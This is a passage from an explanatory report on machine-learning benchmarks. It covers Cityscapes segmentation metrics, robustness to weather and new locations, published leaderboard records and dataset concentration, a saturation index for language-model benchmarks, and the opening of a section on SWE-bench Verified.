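In the official Cityscapes results, PSPNet scores 59.6% and DeepLabv3, a 2017 Google network, scores 62.1% on iIoU, a metric that gives small and distant road users equal weight. iIoU covers only eight of the 19 classes, so it should be compared with mean IoU on those eight, which is 82.0% for PSPNet. The equal weighting therefore lowers PSPNet's score by 22 points. It lowers FCN-8s's score from 58.7% to 41.7%. From FCN-8s to PSPNet, IoU on the eight classes rose by 23 points and iIoU by 18, so most of the early progress also reached small objects.

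Smaller gains were less dependable. The table compares pairs of entries from the same system.

| System | Change | mIoU | iIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENet | Training objective matched to IoU | 58.3% → 63.1% | 34.4% → 34.1% |
| LRR-4x | Coarse labels | 69.7% → 71.8% | 48.0% → 47.9% |
| TuSimple | Version with coarse labels | 77.6% → 80.1% | 53.6% → 56.9% |
| ResNet-38 | Coarse labels and multi-scale testing | 78.4% → 80.6% | 59.1% → 57.8% |

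ENet comes closest to a direct test of Goodhart's law, because researchers retrained it to optimize mIoU, the benchmark's own measure. Its mIoU rose, but its iIoU fell slightly overall and from 47.6% to 42.8% for people. ENet also improved greatly on traffic lights, but iIoU doesn't include that class.

Networks with nearly equal mIoU can also differ widely on iIoU. Mapillary's 2018 network leads PSPNet by 0.8 points on mIoU and by 6.3 on iIoU. FCN-8s leads an early DeepLab entry by half a point on mIoU and by 6.8 on iIoU. The DeepLab entry used half-size images, which probably made it miss many small objects.

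iIoU requires an outline of every individual object, so it can't cover classes such as fence. In 2023, Zifu Wang and colleagues proposed averages that avoid this requirement by computing IoU for each image separately. If a model finds a crowd of 9,000 pixels in one photograph and misses a pedestrian of 1,000 pixels in another, the pooled IoU is 90% and the average over the two images is 50%.

### Edges and the limits of the labels

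IoU is also insensitive to errors along the outlines of large objects. Suppose a model draws every edge of a square object with 200-pixel sides two pixels too far in. The IoU is 196²/200², or 96%. The same error on a square with 20-pixel sides gives 64%.

Boundary IoU, which Bowen Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes this dependence on size by comparing only the outer strips of the two shapes:

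Boundary IoU = |G_d ∩ P_d| / |G_d ∪ P_d|

G_d is the part of the reference object within d pixels of its outline, and P_d is the corresponding part of the predicted object. With d = 4, both squares score 33%.

A second careful annotator who drew the edges two pixels further in would also score 33%, so a strict boundary measure can end up measuring the annotators' habits. The Cityscapes annotators disagreed on about 2% of pixels, or some 40,000 in a two-megapixel image, enough to fill a strip two pixels wide along 20,000 pixels of outline. Researchers can't use this overall figure to work out how high a boundary score could meaningfully go, because it doesn't show how much of the disagreement lies along edges.

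*Semantic Prism* uses a looser measure, the boundary F-score, which counts an outline as correct if it lies within three pixels of the reference. Its six main models rank in the same order by boundary F-score, by mIoU, and on thin and rare classes. But a refinement step in the paper's own system raised mIoU by 11.4 points and the boundary F-score by only 2.6.

### Fog, night, rain and snow

Christos Sakaridis and colleagues spent several days filming in Switzerland for *ACDC* (2021), a dataset of street scenes in fog, rain, snow or darkness. They kept only the parts of each recording where the condition was intense. They also filmed the same scenes in normal conditions, which helped annotators work out what the unclear images showed.

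*Semantic Prism* tests Cityscapes-trained models on ACDC's 406 validation images, with no further training. All the models produced output at half the Cityscapes resolution, so their scores are lower than on the leaderboard.

| Model | Cityscapes mIoU | ACDC mIoU | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | 79.1% | 51.2% | 27.9 |
| Mask2Former | 77.9% | 49.7% | 28.2 |
| GSS | 75.0% | 37.3% | 37.7 |
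| DDPS | 74.2% | 48.4% | 25.8 |
| Semantic Prism | 72.1% | 46.9% | 25.2 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 71.1% | 46.5% | 24.6 |

Five of the six models keep their relative order, although the gap between the best and worst of them shrinks from 8.0 points to 4.8. GSS drops from third place to last, well below the trend of the other five. This is the opposite of CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet's companion datasets, where it scored above the trend.

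The likely reason is GSS's backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. GSS uses ResNet-101, and two other models with that backbone, DeepLabv3+ and DANet, also scored below 40% on ACDC. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) lists published Cityscapes scores of 79.6% for DeepLabv3+ and 76.2% for SegFormer-B0, but on ACDC, SegFormer-B0 is almost seven points ahead. This comparison is loose because the published DeepLabv3+ score may come from a different backbone and image size than the ACDC score. Still, it suggests that a small lead on Cityscapes is a poor reason to choose an older network for bad weather.

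A model can score high on Cityscapes and still be robust. VLTSeg, which Christoph Hümmer and colleagues presented in 2023, starts from an encoder pre-trained on images and captions, much like CLIP. It scored 86.4% on the Cityscapes test set and more than 76% on ACDC without training on ACDC's images. Its drop of about ten points is less than half that of any model in the table. VLTSeg is larger than most of those models, so its size may have helped as well as its pre-training.

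The confidence scores of the models in the table also became less reliable on ACDC. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, rose from less than 2% on Cityscapes to between 9% and 13% on ACDC for Mask2Former, SegFormer-B0, DDP and DDPS. DDP had the highest mIoU on both datasets, but in bad conditions its confidence was the least useful for finding its mistakes. On Cityscapes, a randomly chosen pixel that DDP got wrong had a 94% chance of getting a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen pixel it got right. On ACDC the chance was 71%, compared with 84% for SegFormer-B0 and 90% for Mask2Former. A car that slows down when its vision system reports high uncertainty might therefore be safer with Mask2Former than with DDP, despite Mask2Former's lower mIoU.

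### Artificial weather and damaged images

Photographing and labelling real fog is slow, so many researchers add artificial weather to Cityscapes images instead. Landgraf and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Cityscapes, using the encoder from SAM 2, Meta's general-purpose segmentation system. It scored 76.6% on the ordinary validation images, 54.0% with heavy artificial fog and 46.7% with heavy artificial rain. The score fell despite the encoder's large-scale pre-training, and a change of country or camera can't explain the drop because the underlying photographs come from Cityscapes.

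Five versions of the model were tested, four with different methods of estimating uncertainty and one without any. On ordinary images, the best three were within 0.8 points of each other, and their order changed in the rain. The other two stayed fourth and fifth.

Christoph Kamann and Carsten Rother ran an earlier and broader test in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2019), applying many types of image corruption, including noise, to Cityscapes and two other datasets. *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers* (2020) summarises their finding that design choices within the network affected robustness and that more complex backbones helped. Kamann and Rother used only DeepLabv3+ with different backbones, but *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) extends the comparison to newer designs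 such as Mask2Former and InternImage.

The largest study of this kind, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), covers 76 segmentation models on four datasets. It applied 15 corruptions, such as blur, snow and heavy compression, and recorded each model's worst score. On ADE20K, models with higher ordinary scores also tended to have higher worst scores. Models with transformer backbones were clearly more robust than convolutional ones. InternImage, one of the leading Cityscapes entries, was among the more robust models but still lost a lot of accuracy.

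In the same study, ordinary scores on ADE20K and Cityscapes were highly correlated, but worst-case scores were only weakly correlated. A model that does well on one dataset is therefore likely to do well on the other, but it may not be as robust there.

The developers also tested the models against deliberate attacks. They gave an attacker full access to each model and let it change every colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels. Nearly all the models failed completely, whatever their ordinary scores, so they could barely be ranked on this test.

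The same team ran Cityscapes-trained models on ACDC and found that the average score over the 15 corruptions correlated very strongly with the score in real bad weather, although artificial fog on its own correlated only weakly with ACDC scores. They conclude that researchers no longer need to photograph such conditions. That goes too far, because a correlation shows that two tests rank models similarly, but a developer also needs to know how far the score will fall. Artificial corruptions look like an easy way to shortlist models, which developers should then test on real photographs.

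### Cityscapes models in Sydney

A change of country affects performance even in good weather. For *SydneyScapes*, Lyu, Berrio and colleagues (2025) labelled 756 images from Sydney and nearby towns, following the Cityscapes labelling rules. They tested five Cityscapes-trained models on 162 of the images, then fine-tuned the models on the other 594 and retested them.

| Model | Day | Night | Crowded streets | All images | All images after fine-tuning |
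|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | 46.1% | 34.2% | 57.5% | 54.5% | 77.2% |
| SegFormer | 40.9% | 24.5% | 54.4% | 49.0% | 72.8% |
| BiSeNetV2 | 32.2% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 40.2% | 53.3% |
| STDC | 29.8% | 14.4% | 47.3% | 38.4% | 70.5% |
| ISANet | 28.7% | 16.2% | 46.3% | 38.1% | 68.3% |

All five models did better on crowded city streets than on the day images, which include rural roads and highways. Lyu and colleagues suggest this is because crowded streets look more like those in Cityscapes. For Mask2Former, part of the difference comes from riders and bicycles, on which it scored 0% in the day images.

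Some of the worst results were on things that hardly differ between countries. Mask2Former's IoU for sky fell from 92% by day to 24% at night. Its IoU for traffic lights at night was 8%, compared with 31% for SegFormer, although Mask2Former's overall mean IoU was almost ten points higher. These class scores are rough because there were only about 20 night images, but they show that a model with a higher mean can still be dangerously weak on a particular class.

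Fine-tuning raised Mask2Former's score by 22.7 points. The score for walls rose from 2% to 60%, which accounts for three of those points. Australian walls may look different, or the Sydney annotators may have distinguished walls, fences and buildings differently. The score for people rose much less, from 75% to 83%. The ranking also changed, with BiSeNetV2 falling from third to last. A developer able to label a few hundred local images would have learned little from the ranking before fine-tuning about which of the three weaker models to adapt.

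WildDash tests for more specific problems by including images with hazards such as a dirty windscreen or overexposure, and it reports how much each hazard lowers a model's score. This is more useful to developers than a single average because they can work out a remedy once they know which hazard is causing the problem.

### Objects that belong to no class

A standard Cityscapes model has to give every pixel one of 19 labels, and none of them means "something else". If a mattress is lying on the road, the model may well label it as road. Ordinary mIoU would not reveal the error, because such pixels don't count towards the score.

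SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark that Robin Chan and colleagues released in 2021, contains photographs of unexpected animals and obstacles. Systems must score how likely each pixel is to belong to an unknown object. Rankings can differ from those on Cityscapes, because a model can be very accurate on familiar classes and also very confident in its labels for things it has never seen.

Landgraf and colleagues show that a model with a lower mIoU can give better estimates of where it is likely to be wrong. They marked the more uncertain half of the pixels in each image and measured what share of the model's errors fell in that half. Random marking would capture 50%. On Cityscapes, the marked half contained 76% of the errors for their basic model and 92% for a version that combined ten output networks. The second version scored two points lower on mIoU and took more than five times as long per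 image. Researchers who cared only about the leaderboard would reject it, but it might be useful in a car that could hand control to a driver.

### New uses for the benchmark

As gains in mIoU became harder to find, many researchers turned to other goals on which Cityscapes could still separate methods, such as speed. The official results list a time per image for many entries, and some early ones were far too slow for use in a car. An Adelaide entry took 35 seconds and scored 66.4%. FCN-8s took half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres. ERFNet took 0.02 seconds, during which the same car travels 28 centimetres, and scored 69.7%, more than either. Its iIoU of 44.1% was also higher than that of FCN-8s, so it had not gained speed by ignoring small objects. The times depend on the hardware and are only roughly comparable, but the 25-fold difference between FCN-8s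 and ERFNet is too large for that to matter much.

Cityscapes is also used to test whether models can learn from artificial images. Researchers train a network on frames from a computer game such as *Grand Theft Auto V*, where software can produce the labels, and then test it on Cityscapes photographs. If this worked well enough, nobody would need to label street scenes by hand. Cityscapes suits this test because it is carefully labeled and many groups have published results on it. Its saturation matters less here because a network trained only on game images starts far below the top scores.

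Researchers also use Cityscapes to test learning from few labels. Patel, Camarena and colleagues (2025) built AD-SAM, which combines the encoder of the original SAM with a ResNet-50, and trained it on between 100 and 2,975 Cityscapes images. Under the same limited training budget, AD-SAM beat DeepLabv3 at every training-set size, by about 2.9 points with 100 images and 3.5 with all of them. On BDD100K, a more varied set of American driving scenes, DeepLabv3 was better with 100, 500 and 1,000 images, and AD-SAM moved ahead only with the full 7,000. The Cityscapes results alone would have wrongly suggested that AD-SAM was the better choice whenever labels were scarce.

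Patel and colleagues also report that AD-SAM keeps 84.9% of its Cityscapes score when applied directly to BDD100K. However, that figure is exactly the ratio of AD-SAM's scores when it is trained separately on each dataset, so it isn't evidence that a Cityscapes model transfers.

Researchers probably keep using Cityscapes partly out of habit, especially when a paper reports a small gain on the 500 validation images and no results on other street scenes. But the benchmark is also useful for studying how models perform in other conditions. Because so many groups have trained models on the same images, researchers can test several of them on scenes from Sydney or in fog and compare how far each one falls below its Cityscapes score. Ties at the top of the leaderboard do little harm to this comparison.

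## What records of published scores show about researchers' choices

ImageNet and Cityscapes are far more popular than most benchmarks, so their histories may not be typical. Several teams have therefore used published results to study how long scores keep rising, which datasets researchers choose and who sets the records. Most relied on Papers with Code, a website that collected results from published papers until 2025.

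### Three patterns of progress

Ott and colleagues used the site's data on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Only about half had results from three or more dates. To study how records develop, the team kept only the score curves that had at least five state-of-the-art results over at least a year. Researchers often report more than one measure on the same benchmark, so the 654 remaining benchmarks gave 1,079 curves. A clustering program then sorted the curves into three groups by shape.

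| Pattern | Curves | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% | ImageNet |
| Levelling off | 378 | 35% | UCF101 (recognising actions in video) |
| Levelling off, then a burst | 241 | 22% | PROTEINS (classifying proteins) |

It may seem odd to find ImageNet under steady growth, but the data end in mid-2021, just as its top-1 record was slowing down.

The third group is a warning against reading too much into a flat curve. Of the 619 curves that had levelled off at some point, 39% later rose sharply, and some of the others may have done so since 2021. The second group mixes benchmarks that systems had nearly solved with benchmarks on which they were stuck, because the team judged each curve against the best result on record. The same problem affects the formula that Ott and colleagues used to compare the size of improvements:

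r = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first result)

This measure gives the same result for a record that rises from 20% to 28% and then to 30% as for one that rises from 80% to 88% and then to 90%.

Many results are also missing from Papers with Code. To estimate how many, Ott and colleagues randomly picked 20 datasets and read 365 of the 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. They concluded that the site had captured about a third of the papers that set records. Only 14 papers in the sample had set one, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to just over half. Gaps this large can make a steady rise look like a long flat stretch followed by a burst, if nobody enters the intermediate results. The shares in the table are therefore rough, and they describe only the busiest sixth of the benchmarks.

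### How few datasets researchers use

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used the same website to measure how heavily researchers rely on a few datasets. They applied the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to 133 research tasks such as face recognition. If researchers used dataset i in xᵢ papers, and the task has n datasets, then

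G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σⱼ xⱼ)

The team multiplied the result by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of datasets, to correct for small samples. The coefficient is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one. If a task has four datasets, and researchers use one 70 times and the others 10 times each, the formula gives 0.45 and the correction raises it to 0.60. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. Concentration grew more slowly in language processing, and in some versions of the statistical model it did not grow there at all.

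A shortage of new datasets does not explain why researchers concentrate on a few. In the median computer vision task, 53% of the datasets were created for that task, but researchers used datasets borrowed from other tasks 72% of the time. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation used a dataset designed for it, and many of the others used ImageNet.

A few institutions supply most of the popular datasets. Koch and colleagues credited each dataset to the institution of its paper's last author and found that twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 uses. This method overstates the role of large institutions if they tend to lead collaborations, but that alone is unlikely to explain such an uneven result. Ott and colleagues found similar concentration among vision datasets, with the most popular 5% appearing in as many papers as the other 95%. *DataFinder* (2023), which describes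 a tool for recommending datasets, reports that nearly half of the robotics papers in its collection used KITTI, the driving dataset from Karlsruhe.

Some concentration on the same datasets is useful, because a score means little unless other researchers have used the same test, and large datasets cost too much for every group to build its own. Heavy use also made ImageNet easier to audit. The Berkeley team could compare dozens of models on new photographs only because all of them had been built for the original ones. But when a field depends on very few datasets, a fault in one affects many papers. Koch and colleagues found that the creators of two of the eight leading face recognition datasets had withdrawn them, one over serious ethical violations.

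### Who sets the records

In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) linked about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks to the researchers and institutions behind them. They found that a group was more likely to improve the state of the art if it combined several institutions, included both universities and companies, and kept working on the same benchmark. According to Ott and colleagues, most of these groups paired American or Asian universities with large technology companies such as Google or Facebook.

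This correlation could arise in several ways. Companies bring computing power and private data, which would help even if collaboration itself did not. Persistence may lead to record scores, but a team already close to a record also has more reason to persist. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues caution that the findings can't be extrapolated beyond their 25 benchmarks, which they chose for their popularity.

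### How a leaderboard can steer research

Critics of leaderboards usually argue that a public ranking gives researchers a visible target, which reviewers come to expect papers to beat. Researchers then, they say, tune their systems for the score and neglect whatever it doesn't measure. The evidence for these claims varies widely in quality.

Researchers usually aim to improve a single number. *State-of-the-Art*, a study of benchmarking culture, gives the example of GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. GLUE's makers averaged the task results with equal weight to get its headline score, a somewhat arbitrary choice, like the equal weighting of classes in mIoU. A team that wants to top the ranking has to accept those weights, whatever it thinks of the individual tasks.

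The evidence that such rankings attract researchers is correlational. Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used datasets from 2018 with 20 that hardly anyone had used. Seven of the popular datasets and none of the unpopular ones had their own leaderboard. But half of the popular datasets came from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the others, so reputation may explain part of the difference. Dataset makers who expect a lot of interest may also be more likely to set up a leaderboard. Two of the popular datasets and three of the unpopular ones started as part of a competition. These numbers are tiny, but they don't support the idea that competitions by themselves attract later users.

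The evidence that reviewers demand record scores is mostly anecdotal. Ott and colleagues write that progress on leaderboards heavily influences whether conferences and journals accept a paper, and Koch and colleagues cite a 2018 *Wired* article for a similar complaint. Neither team measured reviewers' decisions. A proper test would give reviewers two versions of the same paper, one with a record score and one with a score just below it. Many researchers would probably expect the first version to do better, but the size of the difference is unknown.

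Experiments provide causal evidence of what tuning does. Retraining ENet for IoU raised its mIoU but not its iIoU, and Kornblith and colleagues found a similar trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and usefulness for other tasks. But these experiments can't show how often leaderboards cause researchers to make such choices. Baidu made extra submissions to the ImageNet server to get a higher score, but that is a single case.

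The last claim is that ranking models by accuracy leads researchers to neglect speed, cost and robustness. Tests of Cityscapes models showed that mIoU can miss these qualities, but it is harder to show that the ranking causes researchers to neglect them. Koch and colleagues point to growing calls for papers to report model size, energy use and fairness. These calls suggest that many papers did not, but the evidence is anecdotal. Researchers later turned to speed on Cityscapes, which suggests that such neglect need not be permanent.

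A change at Papers with Code could provide better evidence. After its revival in 2026, the site began listing frames per second beside accuracy for object detection, and processing speed beside error rate for speech recognition. If papers on those benchmarks start to report speed more often than papers on comparable benchmarks without a speed column, the column is probably part of the reason.

### Can a few datasets stand for general ability?

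The most influential criticism of popular benchmarks concerns the claims people base on them. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world but has arbitrary rooms, including one just for carrots. The researchers think ImageNet and GLUE have the same flaw when people treat them as tests of visual or language understanding. Fei-Fei Li described ImageNet as an attempt to "map the entire world of objects", but the 1,000 categories in its contest included dozens of dog breeds and no kayak.

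Raji and colleagues describe this as a problem of construct validity, or how well a test represents the ability it is used to measure. DARPA's original shared tests covered narrow jobs such as transcribing speech, so researchers could compare the test with the job. No comparable job exists for "visual understanding". A serious test of such an ability would use tasks chosen according to a theory of what the ability consists of, but Raji and colleagues think most designers use whatever data are easy to get. They quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that "legions" of researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

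Later experiments partly support this criticism. Fang and colleagues used practical datasets to show that ImageNet accuracy is a poor measure of general visual ability. But methods rank the same on ImageNet and ImageNot, which suggests that an arbitrary set of categories can still be good enough for choosing between them. Raji and colleagues object to the claims of generality made for benchmarks, but do not deny that benchmarks are useful.

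One argument for shared tests is that they let researchers compare methods. Before the US government released a common face recognition database in the 1990s, most developers tested their programs on their own pictures, so nobody could make an informed comparison. Raji and colleagues report that shared data let researchers in speech recognition and machine translation evaluate an experiment every hour instead of getting new results twice a year. The statistician David Donoho attributes the field's speed to "frictionless reproducibility", his term for the combination of shared data, shared code and open competition. Anyone can rerun a rival's method, check the claimed score and try to improve on it.

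Shared tests can also help outsiders. Well-funded institutions pay to collect and label the data, and a small group can then use it for free and win on results alone, as three researchers from Toronto did with AlexNet in 2012. This argument has weakened as records have come to depend on private data and large computing clusters. The findings of Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest that by 2021 an academic group was more likely to set a record if it partnered with a company.

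Hardt defends benchmarks more broadly in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, arguing that if progress in AI is real, they must in some sense have worked. He adds that this is hindsight and that nobody designed the system on scientific principles. AI researchers put test sets online, although statisticians recommended locking them away. His argument shows that benchmarks did not prevent progress, but not how much they contributed, because computing power and datasets grew over the same years and there is no similar field without benchmarks to compare. The stable rankings on ImageNetV2 and ImageNot are stronger evidence that competition selected better methods.

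This defence depends on developers reporting results on the same tests, which many companies no longer do consistently. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were cited by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single announcement. Developers also described the same benchmark as testing different abilities.

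These figures don't necessarily contradict the concentration that Koch and colleagues found. Koch's team counted how often researchers used each dataset, while the 2025 figures include each benchmark once, however often developers cited it. A few tests, such as GPQA Diamond (science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming), were widely used, but many others were rarely cited. Some of the fragmentation may also come from studying only announcements and blog posts, since technical documents often contain more results.

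Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks more as "narrative devices" for presenting their products than as measuring instruments. That is plausible, but a count of benchmarks can't establish a motive, since a developer of a programming model has good reason to cite different tests from a developer of a video model. Their findings on the tests are closer to the complaint about generality. The makers of popular "general knowledge" benchmarks said they tested knowledge or reasoning in general, but most of their questions were about science, technology and especially mathematics. Companies also have a growing role in making the tests. Of the people who created the 231 benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% at universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%.

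### Who keeps the record

Most of what is known about these patterns comes from one website, Papers with Code. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched it in 2018, and Facebook bought it in December 2019, according to Coursera, an online course provider. Anyone could add a result to the site. The company, by then called Meta, closed it on 24 July 2025. *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*, published by CodeSOTA, one of the sites intended to replace it, lists the live leaderboards among what was lost. The old address led to a Hugging Face page that listed trending papers instead of the highest-scoring methods.

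The data survive in public archives, including Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, which holds about 300,000 links between papers and code. Researchers can therefore repeat the work of Koch's and Ott's teams, but they can't extend it past 2025 without collecting the newer results themselves. The replacement sites do not always match the literature. CodeSOTA, for example, listed an outdated ImageNet record. Another site, Wizwand, had to rebuild its comparisons because papers use different names and definitions for the same datasets. It now uses a language model to group results into rankings, so a reader's idea of the state of the art may depend on how the model groups them.

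In May 2026 Niels Rogge, who works at Hugging Face, revived Papers with Code at a new address. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Rogge, 2026) reports about 3,000 results one week after the launch. Rogge uses AI agents to extract scores from papers and began with well-known models, particularly those in Hugging Face's own software library. This is a practical way to rebuild a leaderboard quickly, but it makes the new record a poor sample of research. A team that repeated Ott's study on it would find many successful models and few of the benchmarks that hardly anyone adopted. Gaps in the record may also matter more than they used to, because AI agents as well as people can use the site's search tool, which Rogge describes in *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search* (2026). An agent looking for the best method may never find one that the site has missed.

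A complete record could still contain wrong scores. On Hugging Face's official leaderboards, which are separate from Papers with Code, developers upload results for their own models. *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026), a post on a web hosting company's blog, reports that the AI developer VIDRAFT audited 1,108 entries across 44 of these leaderboards. None was marked as verified, not even the 11 entries with which VIDRAFT itself held first place. An unverified score may still be correct, but on one leaderboard the top two entries were only 0.05 points apart, so a small difference in how the developers ran the test could have reversed their order.

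## Sixty language-model benchmarks tested for saturation

Akhtar and colleagues calculated their saturation index for 60 language-model benchmarks and found nearly half saturated. That figure depends heavily on how they estimated each test's precision.

### How the study chose its benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues began with 61 reports on new models, published by large developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports used 190 benchmarks, and a search of highly cited papers added only two. The team kept a benchmark from the reports only if it appeared in at least five of them and had public documentation, clear scoring rules, text-only questions and a reasonably current leaderboard. The team then added benchmarks of scarce types, such as multilingual ones, so that it could compare types. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age,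 size, format, known faults and five best scores.

The result is a sample of popular tests, partly assembled by hand. The share of saturated benchmarks in it is weak evidence of saturation among the thousands that hardly anyone uses.

### The saturation index

The index compares the gap between first and fifth place with its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m )

S = exp(−R²)

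Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and m is the number of questions assumed in the calculation. S is 1 when the top five scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7, very high when it is at least 0.9, and very low when it is below 0.01.

Akhtar and colleagues set m to √n, where n is the actual number of questions, rather than to n itself. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and using n would give the largest tests tiny standard errors and very low values of S.

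The choice of sample size greatly affects the result for a test as large as ImageNet's validation set. Suppose the best of five models scores 91% on 50,000 images and the fifth scores 90.5%. Using the square root of 50,000, about 224, gives the gap a standard error of 2.7 points, so R is 0.18 and S is 0.97, which falls in the highest band. With all 50,000 images, the standard error is 0.18 points, R is 2.7 and S is 0.0006, which falls in the lowest band.

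The index also changes for real benchmarks when it is recalculated with the full number of questions. The table lists the published index for five of them, with the recalculated value in the last column.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | S with √n | S with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
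| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |

When Akhtar and colleagues checked this sensitivity by switching to the full number, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

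Using the full number is correct if the choice of questions is the only source of error. But scores also vary with the wording of the prompt, the grading software and randomness in a model's answers, and adding questions doesn't necessarily remove that variation. Using √n allows for it only crudely. In the ImageNet-like case, any gap below about 5.4 points counts as a tie. Running each model several times would show how large the variation is.

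The formula also treats the scores as independent. Since all the models answer the same questions, a paired comparison is more suitable. Let b be the number of questions that only model A gets right and c the number that only model B gets right. A's lead, in standard errors, is then about

(b − c) / √(b + c)

In the ImageNet-like case, a lead of half a point is 250 images. If only model A is right on 1,625 images and only model B is right on 1,375, the lead is 4.6 standard errors in a paired test, compared with 2.7 when the scores are treated as independent. But a paired test needs every model's result on every question, which many leaderboards don't publish.

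Half of Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation is closeness to the highest attainable score, but their formula omits it. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as probable stagnation, yet they still count LiveBench as saturated. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the index to seven writing benchmarks and found high saturation on nearly all of them, mostly with top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar suggests that matters of taste limit how well any model can do. Majumdar may be right, but Akhtar and colleagues warn that their error formula doesn't suit scores given by judges, which are common in writing tests.

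Other definitions of saturation can give different answers for the same benchmark. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices that draws on 64 benchmarks, determines when a benchmark became saturated by how close scores are to the ceiling. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated once more than half of the models exceed 80% accuracy. By that rule, a benchmark could be saturated even if its best model scored well above the second-best.

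### What the index showed

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or above, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Using the full number of questions can only lower the index, so fewer benchmarks would reach these levels, perhaps far fewer.

The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those released in the previous 24 months to 54.5% among those more than 60 months old, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that included many benchmark properties, age and test size had the most consistent effects. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that years of tuning against a fixed test makes scores converge. A simpler explanation is that the makers of older tests designed them to be hard for much weaker models. The study can't separate the two explanations. After adjusting for age, the team found that highly cited benchmarks were not significantly more saturated than others.

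Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them a lower index for the same scores. If the first and fifth models score 91% and 87%, the index is 0.83 on a test of 500 questions and 0.16 on a test of 50,000. The finding confirms that larger tests measure more precisely, but not that the best models' scores take longer to converge on them.

The data did not support several popular ideas about what makes a test durable. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than those with free-form answers. Multilingual tests looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. But tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

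Most surprisingly, Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and private ones, whose test data is hidden. They advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit from secrecy. If two of those four were saturated, the true saturation rate for private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. The labels were also uncertain, since an earlier version of the study counted eight private benchmarks.

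Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with many more private benchmarks. Two studies provide indirect evidence. *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of reasoning, has a public and a private half, and 47 model configurations had almost the same estimated ability on both (correlation about 0.97). But the test is new, so developers had little time to train on the public half. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, compared rankings with and without its unpublished datasets. In question answering, 41% of models moved by five or more places, and the highest-ranked models moved most. The unpublished datasets also covered different material, so secrecy may not be the cause.

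Private tests may be worth having even if they saturate as quickly as public ones. The index measures only whether scores differ, and a model's score can differ from others simply because the model has memorised the answers.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

Memorised answers were one of two reasons OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to establish. The benchmark tests coding agents, language models that work through a task in steps using tools such as a command line. Its 500 tasks come from problem reports on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The agent receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy tests hidden from it. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and removing those with faults.

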